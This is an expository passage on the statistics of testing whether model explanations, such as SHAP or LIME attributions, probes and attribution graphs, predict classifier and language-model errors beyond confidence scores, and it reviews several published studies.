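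A classifier with many classes reports a probability for each class, and looking only at the top one can hide useful differences. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.6. In one, the second-highest probability is 0.39, and in the other, the remaining 0.4 is spread over 100 classes. Images like these may have different error rates, but a baseline that uses only the top probability can't distinguish them. A gradient map can, because it also depends on the other classes' outputs. A feature of the map could therefore seem informative just because it reflects the second-highest probability, which the user already has.

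The fairer baseline uses all the output probabilities. With 1,000 classes, that is too many inputs to fit on a few thousand answers, so a researcher might instead use the top probability, its gap to the runner-up, the entropy of all the probabilities and the predicted class. Researchers can choose among such sets of inputs by held-out loss, as they do for the full model.

### When confidence only reveals the answer

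The predicted label belongs in the baseline because a score can be linked to correctness through the answer alone. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight vision-language models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They split the covariance between confidence and correctness into three parts. Let q be the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and r₁ and r₀ the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. Then

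Cov(C,Z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(r₁ − r₀) + q·Cov(C,Z | yes) + (1 − q)·Cov(C,Z | no).

The first part, the answer term, is positive when the model states the more reliable answer with more confidence. The other two parts measure whether confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones among cases where the model gives the same answer. This decomposition follows from the law of total covariance, which splits any covariance into a part between groups and a part within them.

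One of the eight models, Gemma-4-12B, had almost no within-answer signal. Its average confidence was 0.97 on "yes" answers and 0.905 on "no" answers, whether they were right or wrong. Among slices from patients treated for brain tumours, about 83% of its "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the answer term is roughly 0.25 × 0.065 × 0.38 = +0.006. Among slices from healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the term is roughly 0.25 × 0.065 × (−1) = −0.016. These figures are approximate because they use average confidences pooled over both groups, but the correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models.

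If a user tolerates 20% errors among the patients' slices, the best threshold on Gemma-4-12B's confidence accepts 48.3% of them. Accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence covers 51.9%.

The split holds for any number attached to an answer, including an explanation feature. If heat maps are more scattered for "no" answers because there is no lesion to highlight, scatter will predict errors among the patients, where "no" is the less reliable answer, and right answers among the volunteers. It will do so without carrying any information about individual mistakes. A baseline with a separate intercept and confidence slope for each predicted label already includes the information in the label. With ten classes, this baseline has 20 weights instead of 2. With 1,000 answers, 18 useless extra weights would raise log loss on new data by about 0.009 nats, a quarter of the gain from flag 1, so penalising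 these weights or merging rare classes is worthwhile.

### Noise in the confidence score

Even a well-specified baseline cannot fully control for confidence if the recorded score is noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice-cream sales, which predict deaths in swimming pools because both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which the analyst had only people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability (the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing being measured) of 0.40. The partial correlation between sales and deaths (the correlation that remains after removing the part of each that the control variable predicts) was 0.33 when controlling for the ratings and −0.02 when controlling for the recorded temperature. In 10,000 repetitions, the false link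 appeared 92% of the time.

Now suppose that a model has a true confidence T, and that an explanation feature is related to correctness only through T. The correlation is 0.5 between Z and T and 0.7 between E and T, so it is 0.35 between E and Z. The recorded score C is T plus noise, with a reliability of 0.8. Noise multiplies each correlation with T by √0.8, so C has a correlation of 0.447 with Z and 0.626 with E. The partial correlation of E and Z given C is then

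(0.35 − 0.447 × 0.626) / √[(1 − 0.447²)(1 − 0.626²)] = 0.07 / 0.697 = 0.10.

With 1,000 answers, a test at the 5% level would detect this partial correlation about 89% of the time. More data makes the problem worse, because the correlation is real and a larger sample makes detecting it more likely.

In this example, E adds information to the score shown, so a user who sees only C would make better decisions with E. But E carries nothing other than confidence, because it is a second noisy reading of T. A study that reports a gain over C therefore has evidence only that E adds to the score. Authors often go on to write that the explanation exposes flaws in the reasoning, which would require E to carry something other than confidence.

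The claims differ most when scores are coarse. Stated confidences cluster on round numbers, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that most of their models gave hundreds of slices the same value, such as 0.90. Agreement among sampled answers is noisy because few answers are sampled. If the true rate of agreement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the observed rate among m samples has a reliability of m/(m + 2), which is 0.71 for five samples and 0.9 for 18. With five samples, the partial correlation in the example rises to 0.14.

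Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a model that treats the true quantity as unobserved and accounts for the reliability of its measurement. For one score and one feature, the correction divides each correlation with C by the square root of the reliability. The reliability of a single score is usually unknown, so Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. In the example, the corrected partial correlation is 0.06 at an assumed reliability of 0.9, zero at the true value of 0.8, and −0.09 at 0.7. For agreement scores, researchers can estimate the reliability by comparing two halves of the samples. Drawing more samples or keeping unrounded probabilities reduces the noise itself.

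### Matching and stratifying on confidence

The most direct control compares only answers with similar confidence:

1. Sort the answers into groups, or strata, with nearly the same confidence.
2. Compute the AUROC of the explanation feature inside each stratum.
3. Average these AUROCs, weighting each stratum by its number of errors.

Medical statisticians developed this measure for diagnostic tests whose results depend on something besides the disease, such as age. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives the example of the prostate cancer marker PSA. Older men have higher PSA levels and more cancer, so when all ages are pooled, part of PSA's measured accuracy comes from its association with age. In error prediction, confidence takes the place of age and errors take the place of disease.

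| Feature | AUROC, all answers | AUROC at confidence 0.9 | AUROC at confidence 0.6 | Adjusted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Flag 2 | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Warning sign | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.583 | 0.589 |

Adjusting for confidence lowers the AUROC of flag 1, reduces flag 2 to chance, and shows that the warning sign is informative, though it looked useless when all answers were pooled. The pooled AUROC can be much higher or lower than the adjusted one. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) describes simulated tests whose AUROC is 0.72 at every value of the covariate (the variable being held fixed). The simulation settings imply a pooled AUROC of 0.91 when the covariate is higher among the sick, 0.38 when it is lower among them, and 0.70 when it is unrelated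 to the disease.

The adjusted AUROC doesn't measure the gain from adding the feature. Janes and Pepe stress that a marker can have good adjusted accuracy and little incremental value, or the reverse. For example, a feature may have an AUROC of 0.60 and be unrelated to confidence among right answers and among wrong answers. Its adjusted AUROC is then 0.60 however good the confidence score is, but the gain from adding it shrinks almost to nothing as the score improves.

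Wide strata are the main weakness, because confidence still varies inside them. For example, if a feature is an exact copy of a calibrated score spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, its AUROC over all answers is 0.72. The adjusted AUROC should be 0.50, but it is 0.61 with two strata, 0.55 with five and 0.51 with twenty. Narrow strata, however, may contain only one or two errors, or none. Janes and Pepe also describe a version without strata, which uses regression to estimate how the marker is distributed among healthy people at each age. For error prediction, the E of each wrong answer would be compared with the estimated distribution of E among right answers at the same confidence.

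One can also pair each wrong answer with a right one of similar confidence, but the analysis must then keep the pairs together. Janes and Pepe warn that an ordinary AUROC computed on matched data is biased downwards, because it also compares wrong answers at one confidence level with right answers at another. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) note in *Confound-leakage* that discarding unmatched answers can remove the cases that are hardest to classify, which makes accuracy on the rest look better.

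### Keeping only the confident answers

Some studies test the feature only on answers above a confidence threshold, such as 0.9. This is a single stratum, and it controls for confidence poorly. With the calibrated score above, the error rate falls from 10% at confidence 0.9 to zero at confidence 1, so an exact copy of the score still has an AUROC of 0.68 among these answers. A feature that seems to catch "confident errors" may therefore only reflect that answers at 0.91 are wrong more often than answers at 0.99. Including confidence as a predictor when analyzing the answers above the threshold corrects this.

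Restricting the sample also leaves few errors. The running example has 50 errors at confidence 0.9, so flag 1's AUROC of 0.722 there has a standard error of 0.036. The result applies only to that confidence range, and other features may work better among uncertain answers. The threshold makes most sense when the user wants to know which confident answers to check.

### Residualising

Residualising removes the part of each explanation feature that confidence predicts. The researcher regresses each feature on confidence using the training answers, subtracts the predicted value from the feature in both the training and test answers, and trains an error predictor on the residuals.

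Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this method to control for prompt length. A linear probe predicted whether a small language model's code would pass a programming task's tests. Its features were the 2,560 numbers in the model's hidden state, its internal representation, after it had read the task and before it wrote any code. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.881 for the original features, 0.842 after residualising on prompt length, and 0.657 for prompt length alone.

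A linear regression removes only linear dependence, so the residualised features could still depend on prompt length in a non-linear way. To check this, Di Cicco fitted three non-linear models to prompt length alone. A random forest reached 0.642, gradient boosting 0.649 and a small neural network 0.657, so none beat the logistic regression. If hardly any function of prompt length can do better than about 0.66, leftover length cannot by itself explain 0.842. The check doesn't measure how much the hidden state adds to prompt length, which would take a model with both. Di Cicco also did not control for confidence or difficulty, although the tasks ranged from easy to hard. Applying the same check to an explanation feature would mean fitting several flexible models to C alone.

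When the error predictor is non-linear, residualising a feature can even add information about confidence to it. Suppose the confidence score C is calibrated and takes the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, and a flag appears on all answers scored 0.6 and no others. The table shows the result of residualising the flag with a linear regression on C.

| Confidence | Flag | Prediction from C | Residual |
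|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

The flag could only separate a confidence of 0.6 from the other two levels, but the residual has a different value at each level. The residual's correlation with correctness is exactly zero, so a linear predictor can't use it. But a decision tree can recover the whole confidence score from it, and the AUROC rises from 0.655 for the flag to 0.686, the same as for confidence itself.

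Hamdan and colleagues call this confound-leakage and found it in real data. In an extreme test, they residualised the features of a bank's customer records on the outcome itself, which should have removed everything useful. Instead, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the features had barely changed (their median correlation with the originals was 0.99). When they shuffled the features beforehand to remove any information, residualising again gave an AUROC of 0.98. Shuffling before residualising is therefore a useful check, since any result above chance must come from leakage, but it missed a leak in one of their simulations. A second check is to train the predictor on the part that residualising subtracts. If this part predicts better than the original features, that is a sign of leakage.

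Replacing the linear regression with a flexible one removes the curved dependence of a feature's average on confidence, but the feature's spread can still depend on confidence. If a feature varies more at low confidence, a large residual in either direction indicates low confidence. Shah and Peters construct a similar case, in which the residuals of two variables are uncorrelated but not independent, so testing the residuals for independence would wrongly find a link. The simplest protection is to keep C as a flexible term in both the baseline and the full model, so that any information about confidence left in the residual is already in the baseline.

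### Shuffling and redrawing explanations

Shuffling explanations among answers with similar confidence gives a significance test for any measure of gain. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) studies the version with bins set in advance. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a paper with the same main title, let the bins depend on the observed values of the control variable. They show that bins of only two cases can work nearly as well as larger ones if the distributions change smoothly. For a single explanation feature, the test with pairs takes these steps:

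1. Sort the answers by confidence, breaking ties at random, and pair each with its neighbour.
2. Keep the pairs with one right and one wrong answer.
3. Count a win if the feature favours the right answer, and a loss if it favours the wrong one. Ignore ties.
4. If E adds nothing, wins and losses are equally likely, so compare the count with fair coin flips.

In the running example, about 165 of the 500 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. Flag 1 should win 68 of these and lose 18, which is 5.4 standard deviations from an even split. Flag 2 should win about 36 and lose about 36.

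The researcher must form the bins or pairs from confidence alone. The test is only approximately valid for a continuous score, because shuffling inside a bin treats answers scored 0.91 and 0.97 as interchangeable. If the feature and the error rate both change between those values, the null hypothesis fails inside the bin even when it holds at each exact score. Pairing answers with neighbouring scores keeps this problem small, because with thousands of answers the two scores in a pair are usually almost identical.

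The conditional randomisation test replaces bins with a model of the explanations. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, describe it, crediting Emmanuel Candès and colleagues:

1. Estimate the distribution of E at each value of C.
2. Draw a new explanation for every answer from that distribution, ignoring whether the answer is right.
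3. Compute the chosen measure, such as the gain in AUROC, with the new explanations.
4. Repeat M times. The p-value is one plus the number of repetitions that match or beat the real result, divided by M + 1.

The test makes no assumption about how correctness depends on confidence, but it needs an accurate model in step 1. Fitting that model requires no labels, so a developer can run the system on any number of inputs, record the confidence and explanation for each, and use far more data than in the rest of the study. If the explanation is a single flag, the developer only has to estimate one probability curve. A 300-word attribution vector or a whole reasoning text requires a generative model, and errors in that model can produce false positives.

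Berrett and colleagues' own test keeps the real explanations and reassigns them, giving more weight to plausible assignments. For example, an answer at confidence 0.6 might have flag 2 while an answer at 0.9 does not. The flag appears on 60% of answers at 0.6 and 20% at 0.9, so the current assignment has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the swapped one 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The test should swap them one time in seven, whereas ordinary shuffling would do so half the time. Berrett and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable measure, an inaccurate model of E raises their test's false-positive rate no more than the randomisation test's.

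### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing a language model's right and wrong answers to the same problem holds the problem's difficulty fixed. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for a probe in two ways. It subtracts the average features of all answers to a problem from each answer's features, and it computes the AUROC within each problem before averaging over problems.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty but not confidence, because the tested model may be more confident in one of them. To control for confidence too, a researcher can fit a baseline that predicts which answer is right from the difference in confidence, then a full model that adds the differences in explanation features. Only questions with both a right and a wrong answer contribute, so the result describes questions near the limit of the tested model's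 ability. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) had 73 held-out pairs for such a test, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The method doesn't apply to image classifiers, which give the same answer every time.

Whether to control for question difficulty depends on the claim. A feature that identifies hard questions helps a user decide which answers to accept, so within-question tests understate its value for this purpose. But a researcher who claims that a feature detects faulty reasoning needs to show that the feature does more than identify hard questions.

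### Features that don't need the explanation

Another control adds easily computed features, such as question length, answer format and chain length, to the baseline to test whether they predict errors as well as explanations do. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that trace length, answer form and difficulty all predict correctness, so a probe can score well without using anything else. Its own probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a text-only baseline.

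The marking procedure can create such a shortcut. When Kirin reran a test on grade-school maths problems, 60.6% of the model's responses were marked right under a limit of 224 new tokens. Under a limit of 448, 94.2% of the responses with a readable answer were right. Many of the "errors" under the lower limit were unfinished responses, which any feature related to length would predict.

A useful control for attributions is to compute the same kind of explanation from a network with random weights. Its heat maps depend on the image but not on anything the real network learned. If features from these heat maps add as much to confidence as features from the real ones, the gain comes from the image, not from how the classifier reached its answer.

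Control features rule out only the alternatives they measure, and they have the same problem with noise. Zhao tested a flag for whether a model's uncertainty fell at every step of its reasoning. The odds of carrying the flag were 2.50 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, and the odds ratio was still about 2.37 after controlling for agreement among three samples, chain length and question length. Agreement among three samples has a reliability of only 0.6 if true agreement is evenly spread. The small drop is therefore good evidence that the flag adds information to that agreement score, but weaker evidence that it measures something other than confidence.

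### When confidence comes after the explanation

Controlling for a variable can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to study. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define overadjustment bias as controlling for an intermediate variable on the causal path from an exposure to an outcome, or for a later variable that serves as a proxy for it. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, an analyst who compares only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment will conclude that the drug does little.

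When a language model reasons first and states its confidence afterwards, a slip in the reasoning may lead to a wrong answer, and the model may also lower its stated confidence because of the slip. Controlling for that confidence removes much of the link between the slip and the error. If the explanation then adds nothing to the prediction of errors, a user who already sees the confidence score learns nothing more about them from the text. The reasoning may still have contained signs of the error, because the confidence score may have got its information from the reasoning.

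Controlling for a later score can also create a link. Suppose half of the questions are familiar to a model, which gets 90% of those right and 50% of the others. Out of habit, it hedges in half of its answers to each kind of question. It states high confidence if the question is familiar and the answer is unhedged, low confidence if the question is unfamiliar and the answer is hedged, and medium confidence otherwise. Overall, hedged and unhedged answers are both right 70% of the time. But at medium confidence, the hedged answers are all on familiar questions and are right 90% of the time, while the unhedged ones are right 50% of the time. A user can legitimately exploit this, because the hedging shows that the stated confidence is too low, but it is not evidence that hedging improves answers. *Not always towards the null* similarly argues, as its title indicates, that overadjustment does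 not always shrink an effect.

The remedy is to measure confidence both before and after the explanation. The explanation's gain over the earlier score includes whatever the reasoning contributed, while its gain over the later score is what it adds for a user who sees both the explanation and that score. The model may give a different answer if asked before it reasons, so the earlier score should be the probability it assigns at that point to its final answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained probes for correctness and stated confidence at several positions in the text, and a similar method could show when confidence forms during a chain of reasoning.

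A practical baseline should contain only the confidence scores available when the decision is made. In Kirin, a probe of the first 48 tokens of reasoning added nothing measurable once several finished answers were available to compare, but a system that must decide early whether to stop a long computation doesn't have those answers yet. Grad-CAM and similar methods avoid this problem because they explain a prediction whose confidence is already fixed.

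## Studies of feature attributions and formal explanations

Only some studies of explanations compare a baseline that uses the confidence score alone with a full model that adds explanation features. Many instead rank the answers once by the confidence score and once by an explanation feature, then compare the two AUROCs, so they do not measure the gain from combining the two.

### Attributions for question answering

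Ye and Durrett published the most complete test of the combination in May 2022. They used RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by current standards and answers a question by picking out a span of a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where its answers had an average F1 of 92.2. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. They then tested it, without retraining, on three other question sets. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence that resembles the question to each passage, TriviaQA uses snippets from the web, and HotpotQA asks questions that need several steps of reasoning. F1 fell to 68.0, 62.1 and 66.3 respectively.

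For each set, Ye and Durrett trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 500 labelled answers to predict errors, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 20 random splits. They ranked the answers by the forest's output and averaged the F1 of the accepted answers over all coverages (the area under the coverage-F1 curve). They did much the same for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, applying it to QNLI (does this sentence answer this question?) and MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?), and reported accuracy and an AUC for those two tasks.

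Their predictors used progressively larger sets of inputs:

- The top probability, used directly as the ranking, with no training.
- Several output probabilities. For question answering these are the top five, plus the lengths of the passage and the answer, a baseline that Amita Kamath and colleagues had proposed.
- The same inputs plus counts of each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. This makes 85 features for question answering.
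- All of these plus the total LIME or SHAP attribution to each type of word, which makes 163.

| Inputs | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Several probabilities (and lengths) | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| Plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Plus SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
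| Plus LIME attributions (instead of SHAP) | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| LIME's lead over top probability | 13.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 41.4 | 31.0 |
| LIME's lead over the best row without explanations | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

About half of the apparent gain on the three question sets disappears in a comparison with the strongest predictor that has no explanations, as does at least 95% of the gain on the two inference tasks. If the study had left out the word types, QNLI would look like the greatest success for attributions, with a rise in score from 59.5 to 82.6, but word counts alone reach 82.0.

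The inference tasks behave this way because they have only two possible answers. Anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is right also knows the true label, so predicting errors amounts to solving the task again. The model was right on only 50.5% of QNLI, and a forest that counts the words the two sentences share can do better. Using word types, the forest predicted correctness with 74.0% accuracy, and LIME raised this to 75.0%.

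SQuAD-Adv has by far the largest gain over the best baseline, and its design explains much of this. Its added misleading sentences make the model's confidence almost uninformative. Among the 25% of answers with the highest top probability, the average F1 was 72.4, barely above the 68.0 for all answers. The forest with LIME attributions raised it to 92.3, compared with 82.9 for word types. The most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, which makes sense because the added sentences usually contain the wrong names. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where confidence is more informative, the most important feature was the top probability.

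The forest trained on SQuAD-Adv did not transfer to TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where it scored 72.9 and 71.4, worse than the model's top probability, which needs no training. Forests trained on one of those two sets did transfer to the other, scoring 77.9 on TriviaQA and 77.0 on HotpotQA, but Kamath's baseline scored 77.0 and 76.7 in the same test. For ordinary changes of domain, then, the evidence supports a gain of about one point, when the model's confidence already scores about 76.

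### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

Ye and Durrett included the top probability in every trained model, so the gain from the attributions cannot come just from their adding up to it. However, LIME needed 2,048 runs of the model on masked copies of each question and passage, while the baseline used the output of a single run. The average output over the masked copies is a second measure of confidence, and perhaps a steadier one. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra runs rather than from which words received the weight. Adding the average and spread of the same 2,048 outputs to the baseline would show whether it does, as would shuffling the attributions among the words.

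The forests may also make poor use of confidence. A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and the software Ye and Durrett used sets the subset's size to about the square root of the number of features by default. They tuned only the number and depth of the trees. If they kept this default, the top probability was available at about 29% of splits with 7 features, 11% with 85 and 7% with 163. There are some signs of this weakness in the scores, as the forest with 7 features did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the untrained top probability, and adding the word types lowered the score on HotpotQA.

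The problem grows with fewer labels. When Ye and Durrett trained on 100 answers instead of 500, both trained baselines scored below the top probability on TriviaQA (74.8 and 76.1 against 76.7) and on HotpotQA (75.2 and 74.9 against 75.7). LIME still scored highest, at 77.2 and 76.5, but led the best alternative by only 0.5 and 0.8 points. Fitting a smooth curve to the top probability and adding the curve's prediction as an input to every model would remove most of this problem.

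The study reports that LIME gains 6.4 points over the word-type forest on SQuAD-Adv, with a standard deviation of 1.4 across the 20 splits. The gains are 1.1 ± 0.2 on TriviaQA, 1.6 ± 0.4 on HotpotQA, 0.7 ± 0.4 on QNLI and 1.7 ± 0.9 on MRPC. LIME's advantage is therefore fairly consistent across splits, but the splits reuse the same answers. Each SQuAD-Adv test set contains about 2,060 of the 2,560 examples, so any two share about 80% of their answers. The standard deviation mostly reflects the choice of the 500 training answers and understates how much the gain would vary with new questions.

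Ye and Durrett also tried using the 500 labels to fine-tune the question-answering model itself, then ranked its answers by top probability. This scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above LIME, and 77.6 on TriviaQA, slightly below it. Explanations are therefore most useful when the developer can't change the model, which was the situation Ye and Durrett had in mind.

### The size of verified explanations

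Wu and colleagues compute sets of pixels that provably determine a classifier's answer, and they also tested whether the size of these sets can be used to detect errors. For both handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), they collected 500 images that a network classified correctly and 500 that it misclassified. They first compared set size with the highest softmax probability and judged size to be competitive on both datasets. They then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on both measures with 700 images and tested it on 300. It distinguished correct from incorrect predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for signs.

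Wu and colleagues report these accuracies for the full model but not for a classifier trained on confidence alone, so the gain from adding size is unknown. It is also hard to guess, because a nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances. Sizes run to hundreds of pixels while probabilities run from 0 to 1, so size dominates unless the two are rescaled. With 300 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is above 2 points, so the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points.

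Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions affects accuracy but not the AUROC. If a network is wrong on 6% of images and the classifier is 82% accurate on both right and wrong predictions, then among 1,000 images the classifier would flag about 49 of the 60 errors, along with 169 correct predictions. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be justified.

Explanation size also depends on the kind of image. Wu and colleagues made small changes to the digits, designed to fool a network, which cut the accuracy of their ordinary network from 94% to 24%. Explanations for the remaining right answers averaged 466 pixels, compared with 399 for wrong answers on unaltered digits. A size threshold chosen on unaltered digits would therefore reject most of the right answers on altered ones.

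They also trained a network on altered images to make it more robust. On ordinary digits, the explanation was empty for 52% of the network's right answers and only 2% of its wrong ones, meaning that no permitted change to the pixels could alter the prediction. An empty explanation is a strong sign of a right answer, with an AUROC of about 0.75 by itself. It also means the image is far from the decision boundary, which the confidence score may already reflect.

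Combining two signals doesn't always improve predictions in practice. *ShiftGuard*, which doesn't use explanations, measured how far each image was from the typical image of its predicted class. Misclassified images were farther away on average than correctly classified ones (0.714 against 0.558). But adding this distance to a score built from the top probability and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881 and raised the AURC by 59%. A predictor with ideal weights could have ignored the distance, so the drop comes from how the signals were combined and doesn't show that the distance adds no information.

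### Contests and training penalties

*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes one uncertainty model that receives the original input, the sorted class probabilities and a confidence score, and another that receives the original input and its SHAP values. Comparing the two can show which set of inputs predicts better, but measuring what SHAP values add to the confidence information would require a third model with all the inputs.

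*X-MAP* (2026), a method for spam and phishing filters, groups SHAP values into topics and builds a typical profile from messages that the filter classified reliably. It treats a message's classification as more suspect the farther the message lies from this profile. This distance could easily duplicate the confidence score, because the SHAP values of an uncertain message add up to a smaller total and so tend to lie far from the profile of a confident one. *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification* (Bonnier, 2025) uses Shapley values only to explain the output of an error predictor, not to predict errors.

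Attributions can also change the confidence score during training. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) adds a penalty to the training of a text classifier. The penalty uses t, the model's confidence in an example multiplied by the length of the example's attribution vector. Because the attributions are scaled to add up to 1, this length measures how concentrated they are. For 16 words, it is 0.25 if the weight is spread evenly and close to 1 if one word has nearly all of it. When a misclassified example has a larger t than a correctly classified one in the same batch, the penalty is the squared difference. For example, if the misclassified example has confidence 0.9 and length 0.8, its t is 0.72. If the correctly classified one has confidence 0.6 and length 0.5, its t is 0.30, and the penalty is 0.42² = 0.18.

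Li and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. For BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, the penalty reduced this error from 2.54 to 1.11 percentage points on the inference dataset SNLI. After temperature scaling of both models, the error was 1.14 without the penalty and 0.64 with it, so simple recalibration also provides about two thirds of the improvement. After scaling, the penalty's largest improvements were on data from a new domain. For example, it reduced RoBERTa's error on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, from 11.22 to 1.44. On question paraphrases, however, RoBERTa's error after scaling was slightly higher with the penalty (1.16) than without it (0.88).

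In this experiment, Li and colleagues did not compare attributions with confidence scores as predictors of model errors, or test the two together. They also did not test whether attributions could still predict errors after the training. Users see only the improved confidence score, and a lower calibration error doesn't mean that the score is better at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

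### Attribution graphs of reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used a far more detailed explanation to predict whether a single step of reasoning is right. They replaced parts of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, with transcoders, which are trained to express the same computation through a small number of more interpretable features. For each step, they graphed which input words and features influenced the model's output. They summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. A gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

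| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, best rival score | AUROC, graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.619 | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| Grade-school word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.702 |

In the last two rows of the table, the best method after the graph classifier is the energy score, which combines all the model's logits into one number. The graph classifier performs best in every row, but its inputs include the top probability and the entropy of the model's output, so it isn't a pure explanation score either. When Zhao and colleagues removed these two confidence measures together with some counts of active features from the arithmetic classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896. This drop measures what confidence and the counts add to the rest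 of the graph. Measuring what the graph adds to confidence would require comparing the full classifier with one trained on the confidence measures alone.

The graph almost certainly adds something on arithmetic. The top probability and entropy have AUROCs of about 0.6, and training a classifier on them would have to raise that to nearly 0.9 to match the graph features. But the energy score does much better than either, so a classifier trained on several logit scores together could be a considerably stronger baseline than any of the single scores compared.

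The way Zhao and colleagues prepared the data may also help the classifier. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear how to judge a step that builds on a mistake. A wrong step is therefore always the last one kept from its chain, while right steps come from every position. Any graph feature that changes as the chain grows will then help to predict errors, and a baseline with the step's position would show by how much. Zhao and colleagues did check difficulty, and the classifier kept its lead among expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators.

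Errors were so rare that even a classifier with a high AUROC raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the right ones. Among 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and raise nearly 3,700 false alarms. The true/false task has only about 250 wrong steps, of which about 50 would be in the test set, so its AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

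As with Ye and Durrett's forests, the learned patterns were specific to the data they were learned from. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on word problems, which was worse than the energy score did, and one trained on word problems scored 0.458 on true/false expressions, which was worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance.

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model. In one problem, the model multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets, and the classifier flagged the step. They traced the warning to a feature associated with multiplication and set that feature to zero, after which the model did the addition first and reached the right answer. This is good evidence that the graph captured part of the cause of the error in that case.

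### Written explanations and a placebo

Explanations can also be given to a reader as text instead of to a statistical model as input. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Language models turned each forecast's SHAP values into a short written explanation. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both old by 2026 standards. The program gives no confidence score, so the baseline consisted of the inputs, the SHAP values and the program's past accuracy.

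In one experiment, readers judged which of four ranges the error of each of 60 forecasts fell in. Some saw no text, some the real explanation, and some a placebo, which was the explanation of a different week's forecast. They chose the right range 45.0% of the time without text, 47.9% with the real text and 45.8% with the placebo, and the differences were not significant. Their average stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, in the same order. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains, though the evidence for the placebo's effect is borderline (p = 0.051). The accuracy result is weak evidence against explanations, because 29 of the 60 errors fell in the same range. A reader who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, so the task was probably too hard for these readers to benefit from any text.

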